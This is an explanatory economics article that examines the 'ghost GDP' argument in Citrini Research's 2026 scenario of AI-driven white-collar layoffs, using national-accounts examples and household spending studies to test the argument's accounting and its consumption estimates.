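# The "ghost GDP" argument in Citrini Research's 2028 scenario

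## The February 2026 note and the economic terms needed to read it

The investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay about artificial intelligence and the US economy, on 22 February 2026. It describes a near future in which companies replace office workers with AI, output and profits rise, and consumer spending collapses because the replaced workers have lost their wages. The note popularised the phrase "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy in which people earn and spend. It was about 7,000 words long and appeared on the newsletter platform Substack, and the social media post that launched it drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials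 Attacked the Stock Market*, likened its reception to that of Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which thousands of listeners took for news of a real invasion.

### Authors and status

The body of Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional memo to investors, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on a crisis as if it had already happened. It includes invented news headlines throughout, many about real companies such as ServiceNow, Mastercard and Zendesk. The preface and short closing passage are written from the standpoint of February 2026. In the preface, the firm calls the text "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it aims to prepare readers for "left tail risks", an investor's term for unlikely but very bad outcomes. In the closing passage, the firm says it is certain that some of the scenario will not happen.

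The note gives no probability for the scenario as a whole. A critic can therefore contradict it by showing that the scenario's parts cannot all be true at once, but not by arguing only that the scenario is improbable. Two days later, Shah went somewhat further than the preface in a television interview, which the Taipei Times (2026) carried as a Bloomberg story. He sketched a case in which employers cut 5% of white-collar jobs within 18 months, and he called for a tax on windfall gains from AI.

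Shah is chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. According to the note's credits, he supplied the idea and wrote two companion pieces, and Citrini wrote the memo. James van Geelen, who founded Citrini in 2023, is a former Los Angeles paramedic with degrees in biology and psychology, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026). His newsletter had more than 119,000 subscribers by the time of the note.

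Both men had a financial or reputational stake in the subject. Shah said in the same interview that his firm owned semiconductor stocks and held short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall, against businesses it expected AI to disrupt. Van Geelen's model portfolio held AI-related companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet. According to the financial news site Oninvest, Citrini had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, three of the companies that do badly in the memo.

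Several of the note's critics also work in finance. Frank Flight wrote the best-known rebuttal, summarised in Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). He works for Citadel Securities, a market maker, which makes money by standing ready to buy and sell securities. (Shah had earlier worked as an analyst at its sister company, the hedge fund Citadel, as eFinancialCareers noted.) Sonu Varghese, who listed the note's internal contradictions in Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, is chief macro strategist at a wealth manager that had positioned its clients' portfolios to "ride the AI boom". Economists with no such portfolios to defend could be just as dismissive. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University complained that "very little is based on sound macroeconomics", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous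 market* (2026). These affiliations don't make an argument right or wrong, but much of the early commentary came from people who also had a market view to promote.

### The storyline and the market reaction

The memo's main events, all fictional, appear below. The 2026 dates have now passed, so readers can compare those events with what happened.

- Early 2026: Companies begin to lay off white-collar workers. Profit margins widen, and firms put record profits back into AI computing.
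- October 2026: The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, peaks near 8,000.
- Second quarter of 2027: The United States is in recession.
- Third quarter of 2027: Loans to software companies begin to default, and new claims for unemployment benefit jump to 487,000.
- November 2027: Financial markets crash.
- June 2028: Unemployment stands at 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

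On Monday 23 February 2026, the first trading day after publication, several companies that appear in the note fell sharply. Towfighi, in *Dow tumbles more than 800 points*, reported for CNN that American Express lost 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR 8.89%, while the S&P 500 lost 1.04%. But much else had happened since Friday's close. President Trump had said over the weekend that he would set a new import tariff at 15%, up from the 10% he had announced after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier tariffs. IBM fell 13.15% after a separate blog post in which the AI company Anthropic described how its model Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old computer language. Shares of asset managers such as KKR were already weak because a competitor, Blue Owl, was reportedly restricting withdrawals, according to the commentary in *Stock Market Update*. Choe (2026),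 in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, covered the whole day for the Associated Press, including the losses at companies that AI might undercut, without mentioning Citrini. In CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*, the analyst Adam Crisafulli named worry about AI as the main reason for that morning's losses, but that worry was older than the note, and a fund of software stocks had been sliding since the previous September. The best evidence that the note moved prices is that American Express and DoorDash fell six or seven times as far as the index. But nobody can separate the note's effect from that of the other news, so the evidence supports at most that it was one cause among several.

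### GDP, income and the labour share

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up production, incomes or spending, and the three totals agree apart from measurement errors.

A hypothetical island has three firms, no government and no foreign trade. In one year, a mill grows grain and sells $30 of flour to a bakery. The bakery sells $80 of bread to the islanders. A workshop builds an oven and sells it to the bakery for $20. Together the firms pay $60 in wages, and their owners keep the rest as profit.

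| Way of counting | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Production (what each firm adds) | mill $30, bakery $50, workshop $20 | $100 |
| Income | wages $60, profits $40 | $100 |
| Spending | bread $80, oven $20 | $100 |

The bakery adds only $50, because $30 of its sales was flour the mill had already produced. The oven counts in full, since it is a lasting machine, not an ingredient. The totals match because every dollar an islander or firm spends on a finished product becomes somebody's wage or profit. This identity is also why some economists doubt that "ghost GDP" can exist.

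The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, which on the island is 60%. The rest is capital income, meaning income from ownership. On the island this is all profit, but in a real economy it also includes dividends, interest and rent. Varghese puts the compensation of US workers at just over 50% of gross domestic income (GDP measured as income) and corporate profits at less than 10%. The remainder is taxes, interest, rent, small-business earnings and an allowance for worn-out equipment. Citrini uses a higher figure for labour, 56% of GDP in 2024, down from 64% in 1974, and in the scenario the share drops to 46% by 2028. Estimates for the same year can differ by several percentage points, depending for instance on whether statisticians count part of self-employed people's earnings as pay. A fall in the labour share therefore means little unless both figures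 use the same measure.

### Real and nominal growth

Nominal GDP is the total at current prices. Real GDP leaves out changes in prices and so tracks the quantity of goods and services. Suppose that next year the island's bakery sells 10% more bread at prices 10% lower. Its revenue falls from $80 to $79.20, a nominal drop of 1%, but its real output rises 10%. A real wage is also adjusted for prices, so it measures what the wage will buy. Debts are not adjusted for prices, so an islander who owes $10 still owes $10 after prices and wages fall, and the debt becomes harder to pay.

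The memo uses both nominal and real measures. Nominal GDP grows at an annual rate in the middle to high single digits during the memo's 2026 boom. Its 2027 recession is two consecutive quarters of shrinking real GDP. Productivity, which also booms in the memo, is real output per hour of work, so it can rise while total output falls if hours of work fall faster.

### Who spends the income

The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. On the island, workers spend 90 cents of every dollar they receive and owners spend 65 cents. The workers therefore spend $54 of their $60 and the owners $26 of their $40, for a total of $80, which buys the bread. The $20 they save finances the oven. In real economies, too, people with low incomes tend to spend more of an extra dollar than people with high incomes. Citrini accepts this in the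 memo, although the workers who lose their jobs in its scenario are mostly well paid.

Aggregate demand is all the spending on a country's output. Economists usually write it as

consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports,

where investment means spending on new equipment, buildings and stocks of goods, not the purchase of shares. On the island it is $80 of bread plus $20 for the oven.

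Suppose free software takes over a third of the island's work. Output stays at $100 for the moment, but wages fall to $40 and profits rise to $60. The workers spend $36 and the owners $39, a total of $75, so $5 of bread goes unsold. Statisticians count the unsold bread as investment in inventories, so for that year the three totals still equal $100. The bakery will then bake less, because it won't keep making bread it can't sell.

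What happens next depends on the owners. If they spend another $5 on ovens, aggregate demand is back at $100. The island then makes less bread and more ovens, and there is no slump, although the workers are poorer. If spending on ovens stays at $20, the firms can sell only $95 of goods and cut production to match. With incomes now at $95, the islanders spend 75 cents of the average dollar on bread, so total sales drop again, to $91.25. Each cut is smaller than the one before, and the decline ends at $80, the level at which the quarter of income that the islanders save equals the $20 that firms invest:

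0.75 × $80 + $20 = $80.

So even if the island can still make just as much, shifting $20 from wages to profits can lower its output by a fifth or not at all, depending on whether the extra profit is spent.

The island's decline stops even in the bad case, whereas Citrini describes a loop "with no natural brake". Such a loop requires a further step, in which firms respond to weak sales by automating again, so that wages make up a smaller share of income with every round. Citrini calls the result the "human intelligence displacement spiral", or displacement spiral for short. The memo also uses the term "negative feedback loop", which is confusing because engineers use it for a process that damps a change, as a thermostat does. The displacement spiral is self-reinforcing, with each round strengthening the next.

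### The argument as a chain of premises

Citrini's story depends on at least seven assumptions, which Citrini does not list. The first four make up the displacement spiral. The other three concern new jobs, the financial system and the government, any of which might slow the spiral or speed it up.

1. AI allows companies to produce as much as before, or more, with far fewer white-collar workers, so that output and profits rise while the income that reaches households through wages falls.
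2. Workers who lose their jobs, take worse ones or fear that they will be next cut their spending by enough to pull down consumer spending as a whole.
3. The money that companies save on wages goes to AI computing and to the owners of capital, who do not spend enough of it on other goods and services to make up for what workers no longer buy.
4. Companies that lose sales protect their profit margins by buying more AI and laying off more workers, which sets off another round of cuts in spending.
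5. Displaced workers do not find comparable work in time, because companies adopt AI quickly and the technology keeps improving at the very tasks that those workers would move into.
6. Lost sales and lost incomes cause defaults on private credit (loans to companies from investment funds and insurers) and put mortgages at risk, and the losses make credit scarcer and reduce spending further.
7. Cuts in interest rates cannot bring back the lost wages, and the government does not pay households enough, or soon enough, to replace them.

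## What "ghost GDP" means and whether it can exist

In the memo, Citrini Research defines ghost GDP in a single sentence, as output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". The example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The workers used to spend their pay, and the machines spend nothing. Neither the definition nor the example makes clear which link between producing, earning and spending has broken. Noah Smith complained in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that Citrini uses no explicit macroeconomic model, so readers have to guess at its assumptions. "Ghost GDP" could mean at least three things:

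- unsold output, which firms produce and nobody buys
- output without household buyers, which goes to companies, governments or foreigners
- output without wages, which customers buy as before, but whose proceeds go to owners

Unsold output can enter GDP only if a firm can store it, like the island's unsold bread. Most services can't be stored. If a law firm's AI drafts 400 contracts and no client pays for them, GDP doesn't change, because statisticians value such work by what customers pay. Much of the output in the memo is office work of this kind, so unsold output could hardly explain a boom in GDP. The remark that machines buy nothing doesn't support the ghost GDP argument either. A tractor buys nothing, but the farmer who owns it sells the crop and can spend the money.

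Output that households don't buy is ordinary. On the island in the earlier example, the oven made up a fifth of GDP, and no islander bought it for personal use. Art Carden, commenting on Econlib's *Consumption is not a part of GDP* (2020), said he teaches the categories of spending as "what we do with what we produce". A country that makes fewer restaurant meals and more data centres can have the same GDP as before, so the total doesn't show the change. Columbia Business School's *660 Billion Disconnect Between Corporate Accounting and GDP* objects that, in the short run, debt-funded speculative investment raises GDP just as much as consumption that improves people's lives. Some investment spending also goes abroad. GDP covers only domestic production, as Econlib stresses, so the chips that a US company imports from Taiwan for its data centre raise investment and imports by the same amount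 and add nothing to US GDP.

Output without wages is possible too, but the money that would have been paid in wages still goes to someone. Suppose clients pay $2 billion a year for the work of the 10,000 people in Manhattan, who receive $1.5 billion of it in pay. If the North Dakota cluster does the same work for the same price, the clients still spend $2 billion, but nearly all of it goes to the cluster's owners and suppliers. If rival clusters then force the price down to $0.5 billion, the clients save $1.5 billion, which they can keep as profit or pass on to their own customers.

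Citrini's wording suggests each of these meanings at some point. Money that stops circulating sounds like unsold output. Citrini also describes companies putting record profits back into AI computing, and that spending would pay for output without household buyers. In a late passage on falling tax receipts, Citrini writes that "the output is still there" but no longer passes through households on its way back to firms. This is closest to output without wages, though the wording is loose because shareholders live in households too.

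### The accounting objection

Frank Flight's rebuttal for Citadel Securities (2026) starts from the accounting identity that output equals spending, which is true by definition. If real GDP rises, then consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must rise too. Flight therefore argues that a scenario in which productivity surges and measured output rises while aggregate demand collapses "violates accounting identities".

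The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) dismissed ghost GDP in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* with the words "that's not a thing". Every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone, he wrote, so if labour's share drops from 56% to 46%, the difference goes to the owners of capital and not "into thin air". He also argued that Citrini cannot reconcile a collapse in consumption with a boom in investment. But the accounting identity only rules out GDP growing while every kind of spending shrinks. Consumption can still shrink while investment grows, as when the islanders make less bread and more ovens. Albrecht's better argument, which he takes from another critic, is that nobody has a reason to invest in AI unless customers will have the income to buy what it produces. This argument is about incentives, not accounting, and it casts doubt on how long such a boom could last.

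Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, made a looser version of the objection in remarks that Finviz reported. He invoked Say's law, the proposition that production generates income, and added that whoever receives the income "is likely to spend it". Production does generate income by definition, but whether the recipients spend it depends on their behaviour, and in a slump many don't.

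Flight is more careful. He accepts that AI could cause a lasting contraction if labour income fell and neither investment, government transfers nor foreign demand made up for it. He thinks this very unlikely, because it would take faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, negligible investment and unlimited growth in computing power, all at once. But the identity doesn't imply that a contraction needs all of these conditions. In the island example, software took over only a third of the work, and output still fell by a fifth when investment failed to rise. The example shows that how much lost pay an economy can withstand depends on how much owners spend and invest, which the accounts alone can't settle. Its spending rates were invented, so we can't use it to estimate how much the US economy could withstand.

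### Planned and actual spending

In the national accounts, output equals income even in a recession. Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that US real GDP fell by 4% and real consumption by 5% between late 2007 and mid-2009. Every dollar of output was still a dollar of somebody's income, but total output and total income had both fallen. Because the identity holds at any level of output, it can't be used to predict which level an economy will reach.

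Albrecht gives his own students a similar warning. In *Never Reason from an Accounting Identity, Redux*, he imagines that China stops its companies from trading with the United States. Americans then have fewer goods to consume, they replace some of them with US manufactures, and US workers produce fewer services as a result. The identity holds throughout, but he needs assumptions about how people behave to get from one step to the next. Tracing the effects of wages lost to AI requires such assumptions too.

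Standard economics allows for a shortage of demand, which leaves an economy producing less than it could. In the textbook account, changes in demand push output above or below its potential for a while, and output then tends to return to that level. *When Demand Shapes Supply*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a research organisation, opens with this account but argues that the effects can last much longer, citing the long stagnation after 2008.

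Economists explain how output falls while the accounts still balance by distinguishing planned spending from actual spending. Planned spending is what households and firms intend to buy. Actual spending, as statisticians record it, also includes goods that firms made but didn't sell. The table shows the island after wages have fallen from $60 to $40, while spending on ovens stays at $20. Each year, firms produce only as much as they sold the year before and store any unsold bread.

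| Year | Output and income | Bread sold | Ovens sold | Unsold bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $75.00 | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $95.00 | $71.25 | $20.00 | $3.75 |
| 3 | $91.25 | $68.44 | $20.00 | $2.81 |
| Eventually | $80.00 | $60.00 | $20.00 | $0.00 |

Sales and unsold bread add up to output every year, so the identity holds even as the island loses a fifth of its GDP. In year 1, GDP is still $100, and the only sign of trouble is the growing pile of unsold bread. This is the closest thing to ghost GDP in the sense of unsold output, and it lasts only until the bakery cuts production. In services there is no such delay, because a consultant with no clients adds nothing to GDP from the first idle day, and the income disappears along with the output.

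### Growth in 2026, recession in 2027

The memo's dates follow much the same sequence. GDP grows strongly in 2026 while consumer spending starts to weaken, and by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. "Ghost GDP" can describe only the growth of 2026, and only if companies or other buyers buy what households no longer do. In the recession, output itself falls, and the official figures show the fall. The accounting objection therefore refutes only the idea that GDP could keep rising while total spending collapses, and Citrini doesn't claim that for 2027.

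Output can also grow while spending shrinks if prices fall, as when the island's bakery sold more bread for less money. Real GDP then rises while incomes in dollars fall, which violates no accounting identity. Citrini can't rely on this for 2026, because nominal GDP is growing strongly in that part of the memo. Chen treats falling prices mainly as a relief, since each dollar of pay buys more. He accepts that they might make up for lost wages but assumes that on balance they would not. Companies may keep what they save as profit, and mortgage payments stay the same when prices fall. Households also spend heavily on housing, health care and education, which AI may do little to make cheaper.

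Citrini returns to the idea of undiminished output in the part of the memo set in 2028, when unemployment is 10.2%. The memo gives no GDP figures for that period, so readers can't tell whether output is supposed to have recovered. The remaining workers could have produced enough for it to recover. Flight put unemployment at 4.28% in February 2026. If the labour force stayed the same size, a rise to 10.2% would cut the number of people at work by about 6%, and growth in output per worker of just under 3% a year would make up for that by June 2028. But Citrini doesn't explain who would buy the output after household spending had fallen sharply.

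Both authors later discussed the scenario in public. In an interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast on 27 February, James van Geelen gave it a probability of "maybe 10, 15 percent" (StationLM, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, 2026). He said his own central expectation was probably much closer to that of his critics, but he stood by the piece as a scenario worth considering. He answered Flight's points about the pace of AI adoption and job advertisements for software engineers, but didn't address Flight's accounting objection.

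In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Alap Shah warned that rising unemployment would hit consumption unless governments taxed the gains from AI. Consumption can fall without GDP falling, so that claim doesn't depend on ghost GDP. In March he faced a version of the objection on The Brainstorm, a podcast from the investment firm ARK Invest. According to the summary of the episode, *AI Debate With Citrini Report Co-Author* (2026), Brett Winton argued that the money companies save flows into data centres and AI laboratories rather than disappearing. Elsewhere in the debate, Shah argued that new companies would employ far fewer people per dollar of revenue, which may well be true but doesn't address where the saved money goes. Winton also argued that 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in share prices and a housing crash were inconsistent with GDP growth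 of 10%. In the memo, however, the boom comes before the crash, and growth never reaches 10%.

The prediction market Kalshi's contract on the "Citrini scenario" doesn't test the idea either, because none of its five conditions concerned GDP. The contract would pay out if at least three of them were met. They included unemployment above 10% and a labour share below 50% of gross domestic income. The Odd Lots host Joe Weisenthal remarked that most of the list would fit any financial crash, whether or not AI had caused it.

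### Chen's definition and the velocity of money

Xupeng Chen, who works in the electrical and computer engineering department of New York University, tried to state the idea precisely. His paper of 11 March 2026, which also contains a model of the displacement spiral, is by his own description a stress test and not a forecast. He defines ghost GDP as

growth rate of output − growth rate of total labour income.

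Ghost GDP, in Chen's sense, is the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of labour income. If output grows by 4% in a year and labour income by 3%, ghost GDP is one percentage point, and the labour share falls by about 1% of its level. Provided that both growth rates are adjusted for prices in the same way, ghost GDP is a new name for a familiar statistic, the rate at which the labour share falls.

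Ghost GDP can be positive whether or not the economy is healthy. It is one percentage point when output grows by 4% and pay by 3%, which most people would call a good year, and also when output falls by 3% and pay by 4%, which is a severe recession.

The gap has often been positive without causing a slump. On Citrini's figures, the labour share fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, an average gap of about 0.27 percentage points a year, and the US economy grew in most of those years. Chen's list of the main causes of the seven US recessions since 1973 includes an oil shock, high interest rates, financial crises and the pandemic, but not a falling labour share. In the memo, however, the share falls from 56% to 46% in four years, which implies a gap of nearly five points a year, about 18 times the historical average. The fact that the economy grew during a slow shift of income away from workers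 doesn't establish that it would withstand such a fast one.

Chen also charts a gap since 2020 between growth in real GDP and growth in real personal income, as a proxy for ghost GDP. Personal income is a poor measure of pay because it also includes dividends, interest and government benefits. Some of the money that goes to owners instead of workers therefore still counts as personal income, and changes in benefits alter the gap even when pay is steady.

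Chen's second claim concerns the velocity of money, or how often money changes hands. Economists measure it by dividing nominal GDP by the stock of money. If the islanders have $50 in coins and produce $100 of goods in a year, the average coin pays for finished goods twice, so velocity is 2. In the memo, Citrini writes that velocity "flatlined". Chen argues more exactly that it falls as the labour share falls, because owners spend less of each dollar than workers do. Without government transfers, he makes velocity proportional to

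*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the labour share and *c* is the part of each dollar of labour income that workers consume. He sets *c* at 0.85. The formula then forces owners to consume only 0.15 of each dollar they receive, although Chen notes that empirical estimates are between 0.30 and 0.40. With his numbers, the memo's drop in the labour share from 56% to 46% would lower velocity by 13%. If owners consumed 0.35 of each dollar, the fall would be 8%. Neither is close to money ceasing to circulate.

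Chen cites as evidence the velocity of M2, a broad measure of the US money stock that includes most bank deposits. It fell 36%, from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, which he calls consistent with income moving from workers to owners. But the US economy grew for most of that time, with recessions only in 2001, 2007–2009 and 2020. His explanation also can't account for the whole drop. He puts the decline in the labour share since its 1960 peak at about 19%, and by his own formula even that entire decline would have lowered velocity by less than 15%.

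Chen's derivation is flawed because it assumes that velocity moves in line with consumption's share of GDP, which he puts at 68% today. If that share had fallen by 36% since 1997, it would have started at about 106% of GDP. Velocity covers all spending on GDP, so a coin that buys an oven circulates just as much as one that buys bread. On the island, velocity stays at 2 if owners spend their extra profit on ovens. If they don't, and output falls to $80, velocity drops to 1.6, but this restates the fall in output rather than explaining it. In a growing economy, velocity falls whenever the stock of money grows faster than nominal GDP, for example because people keep more of their savings in the bank.

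Chen predicts that velocity will decline in the years ahead while GDP grows, and he would count the prediction as false if velocity held steady or rose. A rise would be evidence against him, but a decline would prove little, since velocity was falling long before companies began to replace office workers with AI.

The accounting objection applies more directly to Chen's simulations than to the memo. If AI improves rapidly and the government does nothing, consumption in his model falls by 5% to 12% over ten years. He calls the effect on GDP "ambiguous", because productivity gains may offset the lost demand in measured output. Higher productivity lets firms produce more, but it doesn't ensure that anyone buys the extra output. With consumption at 68% of GDP, other kinds of spending would have to rise by between 3% and 8% of GDP to keep GDP from falling. Flight put all US investment in AI at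 2% of GDP in early 2026. GDP could therefore rise in principle while consumption falls, but Chen would need to show where the additional spending comes from.

### The Engels' pause and jobless growth

Some commentators compared the scenario to Engels' pause, a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per head rose but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who had observed the pattern. Lichtenberg reported that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the parallel with Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*. Armstrong had been sceptical of Citrini but thought the parallel might lend the scenario some support. Allen told Armstrong that a new pause had begun in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s.

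The parallel supports only part of Citrini's story. It shows that wages can lag behind output for decades, so ghost GDP in Chen's sense can last a long time. But output kept rising during the British pause, which means somebody was buying it. If Allen is right about the 1970s, the same has been true of the United States for half a century. An Engels' pause is unequal growth, whereas the memo's recession also requires total spending to fall.

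Jobless growth is also different. Output rises while the number of jobs stays flat or falls, but workers who keep their jobs may earn more. If output grows by 3%, employment doesn't change and average pay rises by 3%, then total pay keeps up with output and Chen's measure of ghost GDP is zero.

| Pattern | Output | Jobs | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels' pause | Rises | May rise | Grows more slowly than output |
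| Jobless growth | Rises | Flat or falling | May keep up with output |
| The memo's 2026 | Rises | Fall in offices | Falls behind output |
| The memo's 2027 recession | Falls | Fall | Falls faster than output |

In the Odd Lots interview, van Geelen said that heavy job losses might be harmless. He suggested the country could return to something like the 1950s, when a smaller share of adults worked, but with much higher productivity. But many adults without jobs in the 1950s shared the wage of someone they lived with. People who lose their salaries to AI would have to live on savings, a partner's pay, a worse job or government benefits, and their spending would depend on how much of the lost income these replaced.

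## How lost jobs become lost consumer spending

The memo's example of a displaced worker is a friend who earned $180,000 a year as a senior product manager at the software company Salesforce. She loses her job, searches for six months and then earns $45,000 driving for Uber. Cases like hers reduce consumer spending in three ways. Workers like her have less to spend. They also compete with people who already drive or deliver for a living, which pushes down pay for that work. And professionals who still have jobs start saving more in case they lose them. Citrini adds that the effect comes late, because well-paid workers can live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back.

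Citrini estimates that when white-collar employment falls by 2%, discretionary consumer spending, which goes to things people could do without, such as holidays and restaurant meals, falls by 3–4%. The more spending falls for each job lost, the fewer layoffs it takes to start the displacement spiral.

### Spending after a job loss

Most households cut their spending by much less than the income they lose. *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) used monthly bank transactions and government payroll records to follow 10,002 customers of Denmark's largest bank who lost their jobs. At first the lost wages came to about half of the household's disposable income. Over two years, government benefits replaced two-thirds of the lost wages, and households cut their spending by 30% of the remaining loss, or about $3,000 for a household that was $10,000 short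 after benefits. They covered about half of the remaining loss by saving less or drawing on bank balances and investments. Money from relatives and other sources, a spouse's extra earnings and lower debt payments covered most of the rest.

Danish benefits last for up to two years, whereas American ones usually end after six months. In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used JPMorgan Chase bank accounts to follow 182,000 US households that received unemployment benefit between 2014 and 2016. The households' spending on nondurables, such as groceries and fuel, fell by 6% when the job ended, by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted, and by another 12% when benefits ran out. *Consumption Smoothing During the Financial Crisis* used a US panel survey from the time of the crisis that covered all household spending. It found a bigger early drop, to about 83% of the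 earlier level by the second month of unemployment.

None of these averages shows the two or three quarters of normal spending that Citrini describes. The largest drop in the JPMorgan data comes after about six months, but because benefits stop, not because savings run out. But Citrini's claim is about people with plenty of savings, and both bank studies found that households with more liquid assets (money they can access quickly) cut their spending by less. The typical household in Ganong and Noel's sample had only about $4,000 of such assets. A well-paid worker with a year's salary in the bank could easily keep spending normally for more than three quarters.

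However, savings can't explain why new claims for unemployment benefits in the memo jump only after the recession has begun. Laid-off workers with savings may delay cutting their spending, but they have little reason to delay claiming benefits. The recession must therefore start with earlier, smaller layoffs or with spending cuts by people who still have their jobs.

### Lasting falls in pay

After two years, the Danish workers' wages had recovered slightly more than half of their initial drop. The product manager's pay stays low, though, and savings can make up for a year of low pay but not a decade of it. *Income Shocks and their Transmission into Consumption* (2024), a review of some 20 years of research, concludes that household consumption responds more strongly to permanent changes in income than to temporary ones. It also reports large differences in how households respond, which their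 observable characteristics don't fully explain.

The spending of households that already live on each income gives a rough estimate of how far hers would eventually fall. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the second-lowest fifth of US households had an average income of $46,080 in 2025 and spent $51,405. The second-highest fifth had an average income of $126,349 and spent $92,250, while the highest fifth had an average income of $286,188 and spent $159,512. A straight line between those last two points gives spending of about $115,000 for a household on $180,000. If the product manager ended up spending like the households on $46,080, she would cut her spending by about $64,000, or 55%, which is 47 cents for every dollar of pay she lost.

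The comparison is crude because households on $46,000 include pensioners and people having one bad year, who can spend more than they earn. The survey also counts pension contributions as spending, and the product manager may have a partner with a good salary. Still, the comparison suggests that the Danish figure of 30% is too low for a permanent loss.

High earners probably cut their spending by less than poorer households do for each dollar they lose, because they have more wealth to fall back on. The estimates in *Consumption Partial Insurance in the Presence of Tail Income Risk* (2023) support this. They also show that lasting losses change spending by more than gains of the same size do, and that high-income households face a greater risk of very large losses. When such losses occur, the consumption of high-income households can therefore fall further than that of poorer households.

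Benefits would replace little of the income lost in a 75% pay cut. Denmark caps its payments at around $3,000 a month, a fifth of the product manager's old salary. The Danish job losers had earned roughly $70,000 a year on average, so the study is weak evidence about people who lose top salaries. It also measures what happens when one person loses a job while most friends and relatives keep theirs. If whole professions lost income at once, friends and relatives would have less help to give.

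The effect on other people's pay is harder to measure, and Citrini gives no figure for it. Futurism's *Feeling Blue* quotes Shah as saying that displaced office workers would have to move into gig and blue-collar work, which "puts pressure on the entire labor market". Total US employment was 159 million in mid-2026, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). If half of those jobs are white-collar, as Citrini assumes, losing 2% of the white-collar jobs would displace about 1.6 million people. If they all moved into the other half of the labour market, the number of workers there would rise by only 2%. But a disproportionate share would go into work that anyone with a car can start quickly, and pay for that work could drop sharply.

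Some of the money that drivers lose would go to passengers as lower fares or to Uber as higher profits, so total spending would fall by less than drivers' pay. It would probably still fall, because drivers tend to spend more of each dollar than shareholders do.

### Checking the 3–4% figure

Citrini states that white-collar workers hold 50% of US jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, but gives no source for either number. The share of jobs depends heavily on the definition of white-collar work. Axios counts 34 million jobs, or 22% of the total, in the core white-collar sectors, but that count leaves out white-collar workers in other sectors, such as a hospital's accountants.

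Even on Citrini's own figures, the direct effect is too small. Suppose that 2% of white-collar workers lose their jobs, that they are typical of the group, and that they stop all discretionary spending. Such spending then falls by

2% × 75% = 1.5%,

which is at most half of what Citrini claims. If they cut back by less, the people who keep their jobs must make up a larger part of the fall. These account for 98% of white-collar spending, or 73.5% of all discretionary spending. The last column below shows how much they would have to cut back to bring the total fall to between 3% and 4%.

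| Cut by those who lose their jobs | Direct effect on discretionary spending | Cut needed from white-collar workers who keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 2.0–3.4% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 3.1–4.4% |
| 17% | 0.26% | 3.7–5.1% |

The 17% is the early drop in total spending found in the US panel survey. Discretionary spending would presumably drop by more, so the actual drop for high earners in the first months may be between the last two rows. In both rows, people who never lost their jobs account for at least three-quarters of the fall.

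Citrini's explanation is that the layoffs fall on the highest earners, who spend far more than other people. It says the top 20% of earners account for roughly 65% of all consumer spending. Two per cent of white-collar workers is 1% of all workers. If all of them were in the top fifth, and each household had one earner, they would make up a twentieth of that group and account for a twentieth of its spending, which is 3.25% of all consumer spending. This is within Citrini's range, but it requires every lost job to be in the top fifth and everyone who loses one to stop spending altogether. If they halved their spending instead, total consumer spending would fall by about 1.6%. Discretionary spending would fall by a somewhat larger percentage, since people cut holidays before groceries.

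### Caution among people who keep their jobs

The cutbacks in the table's last column are modest. A family that spends $2,000 a month on things like restaurants and trips would need to cut $40 to $100. Because so many people keep their jobs, small cutbacks among them can reduce total spending more than all the cutbacks by the unemployed. This makes Citrini's 3–4% possible, but it also means the ratio of lost spending to lost jobs isn't fixed. The same layoffs could have almost no further effect if people see them as a problem for software companies, or a much larger one if everybody expects to be laid off next.

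Signs of such fear appeared before the note came out. Fortune (2026) reported in January that worries about job security over the next five years were especially high among well-paid and well-educated consumers in the University of Michigan's survey. A survey by the research firm Morning Consult found that sentiment among people earning more than $100,000 fell by 10.5 points. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the strategist Albert Edwards expected the US saving rate, which had been falling, to level off or rise. He argued that consumption would stop growing if the rate levelled off, and would shrink if the rate rose because people became cautious.

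But people who say they are worried don't always spend less. Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, estimated that spending by the top fifth of households grew by 4% after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while spending by everyone else did not grow (Pringle 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). Ganong and Noel's results also give some reason to doubt that people cut back before they lose income. The households in their study could see months ahead that their benefits would end, but they made their biggest cut only when the money stopped. Those households had little to save, though, so a nervous professional on a full salary may behave differently.

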